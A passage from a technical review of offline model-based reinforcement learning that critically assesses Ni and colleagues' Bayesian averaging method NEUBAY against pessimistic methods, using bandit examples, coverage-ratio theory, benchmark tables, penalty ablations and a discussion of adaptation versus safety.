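Ni and colleagues trained agents for a two-armed bandit on ten episodes of 100 steps, all on the familiar arm, which pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The agents had different penalties for disagreement between their reward models, and one had no penalty. In the tests, the hidden arm paid 1 with probability 0.01, 0.3, 0.55, 0.7 or 0.99, with 20 episodes of 100 steps for each value.

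The models' predictions differ far more for the hidden arm, so a strong enough penalty makes the agent choose the familiar arm at every step and earn 0.5 per step on average. The agent described earlier, which had no penalty, lost a little when the hidden arm was worse and gained clearly more when it was better.

The expected reward per step is easy to calculate for an agent that tries the hidden arm ten times, keeps it if it yields a reward at least six times, and otherwise returns to the familiar arm.

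| Chance that the hidden arm pays | Always the familiar arm | Ten tries, then decide | Always the better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Ten tries cost at most 5 units of expected reward, while a good hidden arm can add almost 50.

Ni and colleagues conclude that averaging does best on low-quality data, where good actions are rare, and loses a little performance to exploration on high-quality data. The choice of tests matters, because three of the five hidden arms are better than the familiar one. If a skilled operator had compared both arms before collecting the data, the hidden arm would usually be the worse one. The result also depends on the networks' random initialization, which led to predictions for the hidden arm on both sides of 0.5. If all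 the predictions had fallen below 0.5, an agent that averaged them would have had no reason to try that arm.

### Coverage ratios

Ni and colleagues support the experiment with a theorem about how well a dataset covers a policy. For model i, take the squared total variation distance between its predictions and the true ones. Let x_i(π) be the average of this error over the state–action pairs that policy π visits in model i, and y_i its average over the pairs in D. Then

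robust coverage ratio = max_i x_i(π)/y_i,

Bayesian coverage ratio = Σ_i w_i x_i(π) / Σ_i w_i y_i.

A high ratio means the models are much worse where the policy goes than where the data are. The Bayesian ratio is a weighted average of the separate ratios x_i/y_i, so it can't exceed the robust one. It can be finite even when the robust ratio is infinite. Suppose model 1 has an error of 0.01 everywhere, while model 2 is exact on the data but has an error of 0.25 where the policy goes. Model 2's ratio is infinite, but with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the Bayesian ratio is 0.034/0.009, or about 3.8.

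If the true model is one of N candidates, the Bayes-optimal policy's regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8 r_max/(1 − γ)² × √(C ln(N/δ)/|D|),

where |D| is the number of transitions and C is the larger of two Bayesian ratios, one for the Bayes-optimal policy and one for the truly optimal policy. This needs a great deal of data to be informative. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99, 100 models, δ = 0.05, C = 1 and a million transitions, the bound is about 221, although regret can't exceed 200.

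The main theorem is that, in some problems, the Bayes-optimal policy beats the robust one by a margin that grows with the gap between the two ratios. The proof constructs a bandit whose rarely tried arm gives a reward with probability 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and the true value is 1/2 + ε. If the true value were 1/2 − ε, the robust policy would have been right and exploring would have reduced the reward. The proof also combines a bound that holds with probability at least 7/8 and another that holds with probability at least 1/8, without showing that both hold for the same dataset. Even if the proof were fixed, the theorem would show only that averaging can outperform pessimism.

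### NEUBAY on 33 datasets

NEUBAY, which maximises the average return over 100 networks, is the most complete test of averaging on harder tasks. The table compares its average scores with those of the best pessimistic model-based method.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
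| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

On Adroit, ReBRAC, a pessimistic method without a dynamics model, averages 35.2.

VIPO's lead over NEUBAY on D4RL locomotion comes entirely from one dataset, hopper-medium, where VIPO scores 107.7 and NEUBAY 54.2. On the other 11 datasets, NEUBAY averages 82.5 and VIPO 81.4.

NEUBAY has the highest score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of these leads are statistically significant. Its lead is under one point on three of the seven. Its largest lead is on the medium dataset for walker2d, where it scores 106.4 and the next-best method scores 95.5.

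Ni and colleagues sort the datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by how many different actions they cover. They count NEUBAY among the best if its score is not significantly different from the highest one in a t-test.

- On low-quality data, it is among the best on 5 of 11 datasets.
- On medium-quality data with moderate coverage, it is among the best on 5 of 7.
- On medium-quality data with narrow coverage, it is among the best on only 3 of 15.

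The test makes it easier for methods with highly variable results to count as among the best. On hopper's random dataset, NEUBAY averages 24.5 over six runs, with a standard deviation of 28.5. The best method averages 33.4, but this gap is smaller than NEUBAY's standard error, so NEUBAY counts as among the best. Ni and colleagues also describe its performance as reasonable on 10 of the 11 low-quality datasets, yet it scores 0.0 on three of them. All three are Adroit tasks on which most other methods also score low.

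Average scores are less favourable for low-quality data. The next table groups the 21 locomotion datasets in the same way and adds MOBILE, which penalises disagreement between models.

| Locomotion data | Datasets | NEUBAY | VIPO | MOBILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 6 | 37.2 | 42.1 | 33.1 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 6 | 104.5 | 104.4 | 100.3 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 9 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 78.4 |

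NEUBAY beats MOBILE but not VIPO on low-quality data, so the lesson from the bandit applies only partly. This is possibly because a random policy for a walking robot tries many different actions, so its data are poor in a different way from data on a single arm. NEUBAY's weakness on narrow data is clearer, although most of its gap to VIPO there comes from three of the nine datasets.

NEUBAY does worst on AntMaze. It reaches the goal about 70 per cent of the time in the smallest maze, between 13 and 19 per cent in the medium one and almost never in the large one, where LEQ succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. Ni and colleagues attribute this to narrow data, the difficulty of modelling the ant's frequent contact with the ground, and a reward that comes only at the goal.

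### Adding a penalty to the same algorithm

VIPO differs from NEUBAY both in being pessimistic and in training its dynamics models to reproduce the behaviour policy's values, which may make them better models. To isolate the effect of pessimism, Ni and colleagues added a penalty to NEUBAY and left the rest unchanged. At each simulated step they subtracted the ensemble's disagreement, divided by its average on the dataset and multiplied by a penalty strength. The Adroit and AntMaze averages leave out datasets on which NEUBAY scores close to zero.

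| Penalty strength | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

Small penalties hardly change the D4RL average, but large ones lower it a lot. On AntMaze, even the smallest penalty eliminates most of the successes. The ant gets no reward until it has crossed the maze but is penalized at every step, so the total penalty can easily exceed the reward for reaching the goal. A lack of this kind of pessimism therefore can't explain NEUBAY's poor results on AntMaze.

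The penalty affects some datasets much more than the averages show. With the right penalty, the score on hopper's medium dataset rises from 54.2 to 105.8, almost level with VIPO. Hopper's random dataset rises from 24.5 to 48.2, and one Adroit dataset from 20.8 to 35.9. Each of these gains requires a different penalty strength. The gain on hopper's medium dataset alone would raise the D4RL average by 4.3 points, but no strength raises that average by more than 0.3. The strength that produces this gain must therefore lower scores on the other 11 datasets by at least 4 points on average.

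The effect also depends on data quality, as in the bandit. Heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets but hardly affected those on the medium-expert datasets, which already contain good behaviour. But a penalty doesn't always help when coverage is narrow. On two other narrow datasets, NEUBAY stayed below the best methods whatever penalty it used.

As in the other ablations, the comparison somewhat favours the version without a penalty because it reuses settings tuned for the default, and even that version has some caution built in.

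### Pessimism and rollout length

A penalty can also compensate for a problem unrelated to model error. Sims and others (2024), whose work Ni and colleagues build on, studied the effect of replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. The disagreement penalty then vanishes, and methods with short rollouts badly overestimate values because of the critic's uncorrected estimates at the end of each rollout. Part of the benefit of pessimism in such methods therefore comes from holding these estimates down.

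NEUBAY uses long rollouts to tackle the same problem without a penalty, but long rollouts can also be combined with pessimism. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a dynamics model for rollouts that last a whole episode. Ni and colleagues report that ADM-v2 performs strongly with an uncertainty penalty and 1,000-step rollouts. Long rollouts helped it most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could lower its scores when the penalty was weak. This fits NEUBAY's need to stop rollouts early where its models disagree, since without a penalty nothing else discourages the policy from exploiting the models' errors.

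Another recent method limits the policy to familiar behaviour instead. Park, Park and colleagues, in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2026), train a model to predict the state that follows a whole sequence of actions. A long rollout then needs fewer predictions, so errors have fewer chances to build up. The agent chooses among sequences drawn from a model of the behaviour policy, which keeps it from exploiting the dynamics model's errors on unfamiliar actions. On hard tasks with up to 100 million transitions, the method did best among offline model-based methods, especially when the tasks had long horizons. Caution can therefore still be useful with large datasets. But staying close to recorded behaviour may sacrifice little performance with so much data, because the recordings include many kinds of behaviour.

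### Methods that weight models by value

Over 18 D4RL datasets, PSPO, which Lin and colleagues call pessimism-free, averages 91.2, while the deliberately pessimistic PhyB and PMDB average 91.0 and 88.2, respectively.

The difference between PSPO and PhyB is too small to favour either approach, since a change of 4 points on one of the 18 datasets would reverse their order. PMDB's gap of about 3 points is larger, but a single failure like NEUBAY's on hopper could produce it. PSPO and PhyB also limit how much the policy changes at each update, which may explain their similar scores more than their beliefs do.

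PhyB's ablation on medium-expert data varied how many models it keeps. The best setting drew five models and kept all of them (N = k = 5), while the default draws ten and keeps the five with the lowest values. Lin, Wang and Zheng prove that, for a fixed k, drawing more models makes PhyB more pessimistic on average, so the best setting was less pessimistic than the default.

The ablation supports dropping fewer models, at least on data that contain expert behaviour. It doesn't show that a plain average would suffice, because PhyB gives more weight to low values even when it keeps every model. With the default λ of 0.33 and models valued at 2, 4, 6 and 8, the lowest would get 99.8 per cent of the weight. If the values differed by much less than 0.33, the weights would be almost equal.

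On a liquidation task, in which the agent must convert an asset at a fluctuating rate before a deadline, PhyB scores 101.6, TD3+BC, which has no dynamics model, scores 100.4, and RAMBO scores 99.6. RAMBO had the same mean return in the currency exchange task used to test 1R2R, so these scores are probably mean returns from that task. If so, PhyB has only a small lead even over averaging, because 1R2R without its reweighting had a mean return of 99.7. RAMBO's CVaR in the currency exchange task was only 28.7, so a method can have a mean return near 100 and still do badly in its worst episodes.

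### How comparable are the scores?

NEUBAY's average score of 80.1 is over 12 datasets, while PSPO's 91.2 is over 18, including expert and full-replay datasets that the 12 leave out. Scores tend to be high on those datasets, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. For example, a method that averaged 80 on the 12 datasets and 105 on the six extra ones would average about 88 on all 18.

Most comparisons also reuse published scores. Ni and colleagues took their baseline scores from earlier papers, which trained the agents for one to three million steps, while NEUBAY's agents trained for two million on D4RL locomotion. Published scores for the same algorithm can also differ widely. On AntMaze, MOBILE averages 0.0 in one set of results and 28.9, as high as NEUBAY's average, in another set with different tuning.

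Tuning is a further problem. Ni and colleagues tuned NEUBAY in the true environment, which is common practice for these benchmarks, whereas Lin, Wang and Zheng report results with fixed settings. Choosing the best of several noisy scores produces the same selection effect as model exploitation. On walker2d's medium dataset, NEUBAY's six runs have a standard deviation of 23, so their average has a standard error of about 9. If all 15 combinations of settings were equally good and equally noisy, the best average would be about 16 points too high. NEUBAY's lead there is 11 points. The settings probably aren't equally good, so this calculation doesn't show that selection produced the lead, but a fresh set of runs with the chosen settings would be stronger evidence of an advantage.

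A user with only a dataset can't tune this way, and would have to know beforehand that hopper's medium dataset needs a penalty and that similar datasets don't.

### One episode in an unchanged environment

The standard tests also give an adaptive agent little chance to benefit from what it learns. The test environment is the one that produced the data. The score is an average over separate episodes, and the agent's memory starts empty in each one, so anything it learns can help only in the rest of that episode.

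The earlier example, in which a safe action gives 0.6 per step and a risky one gives 1 under model A and 0 under model B, shows how much this matters. Let w be the weight of A, n the number of steps for which the agent can use the result, counting the try itself, and c the loss from a failed try. Trying the risky action gains 0.4 per step under A, so it raises the expected return if

0.4nw > c(1 − w).

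| If the risky action fails, the agent loses | Smallest w worth trying, one episode of 10 steps | Ten episodes with memory kept |
|---|---|---|
| One step's reward (0.6) | 13% | 1.5% |
| A whole episode's reward (6) | 60% | 13% |
| 1,000, through lasting damage | 99.6% | 96% |

Hopper and walker2d resemble the middle row, because an episode ends when the robot falls. An agent that falls while testing a faster gait loses the rest of the episode and starts the next one with no memory of the fall. If the agent were tested over ten episodes and kept its memory between them, trying the faster gait would be worthwhile at a much lower probability of success. Such a test would also separate how good the policy is at first from how much it improves, which the usual score combines. NEUBAY performs about as well without memory on most locomotion datasets, which shows that the usual score depends mainly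 on how good the policy is at first.

### Adaptation and safety

Ni and colleagues argue in a September 2026 position paper that researchers should judge a policy that will keep learning partly by how effectively it improves after deployment, which requires tests that extend beyond a single fresh episode. The improvement may come from memory alone, planning at test time, or temporary or lasting changes to the policy's parameters.

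Their main argument is that caution can mean missing better actions. A policy that gives an action a probability of 0.0001 tries it once in 10,000 choices on average, so later training may never reveal that the action is good. They cite evidence from language models that reinforcement learning often just shifts probability among behaviours the model already has. Further training can even narrow the range of behaviours. Deployment conditions may also change after the data are collected, so the best recorded action may no longer be the best one.

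The case for conservatism is strongest in the last row of the table. When a failed try causes lasting damage, keeping memory for ten episodes lowers the required probability only from 99.6 to 96 per cent. An average over the posterior includes such losses only if some of the models predict them. In the corridor example, no network had learned that there was a wall, so an agent that averaged over the networks would have walked into it. Pessimism based on disagreement would have failed too, because all the networks agreed. A penalty for leaving the recorded behaviour could still have stopped the agent, because such a penalty doesn't depend on what the models predict.

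Ni and colleagues accept part of this argument. They recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation after deployment, and suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty where safety is critical. In the position paper they add that adaptability and safety don't conflict, because a policy can stay risk-averse while it uses new evidence. The work they cite for this appears to be 1R2R, whose belief stays frozen while the agent acts. RA-BAMCP is a better example, since it updates its belief while optimising CVaR. In the betting game, though, it was so cautious that it almost never bet, so it learned almost nothing about the odds. A risk-averse agent can use evidence it gets without risk, but if only a dangerous action would provide the evidence, it has to give up either some safety or the chance to learn.
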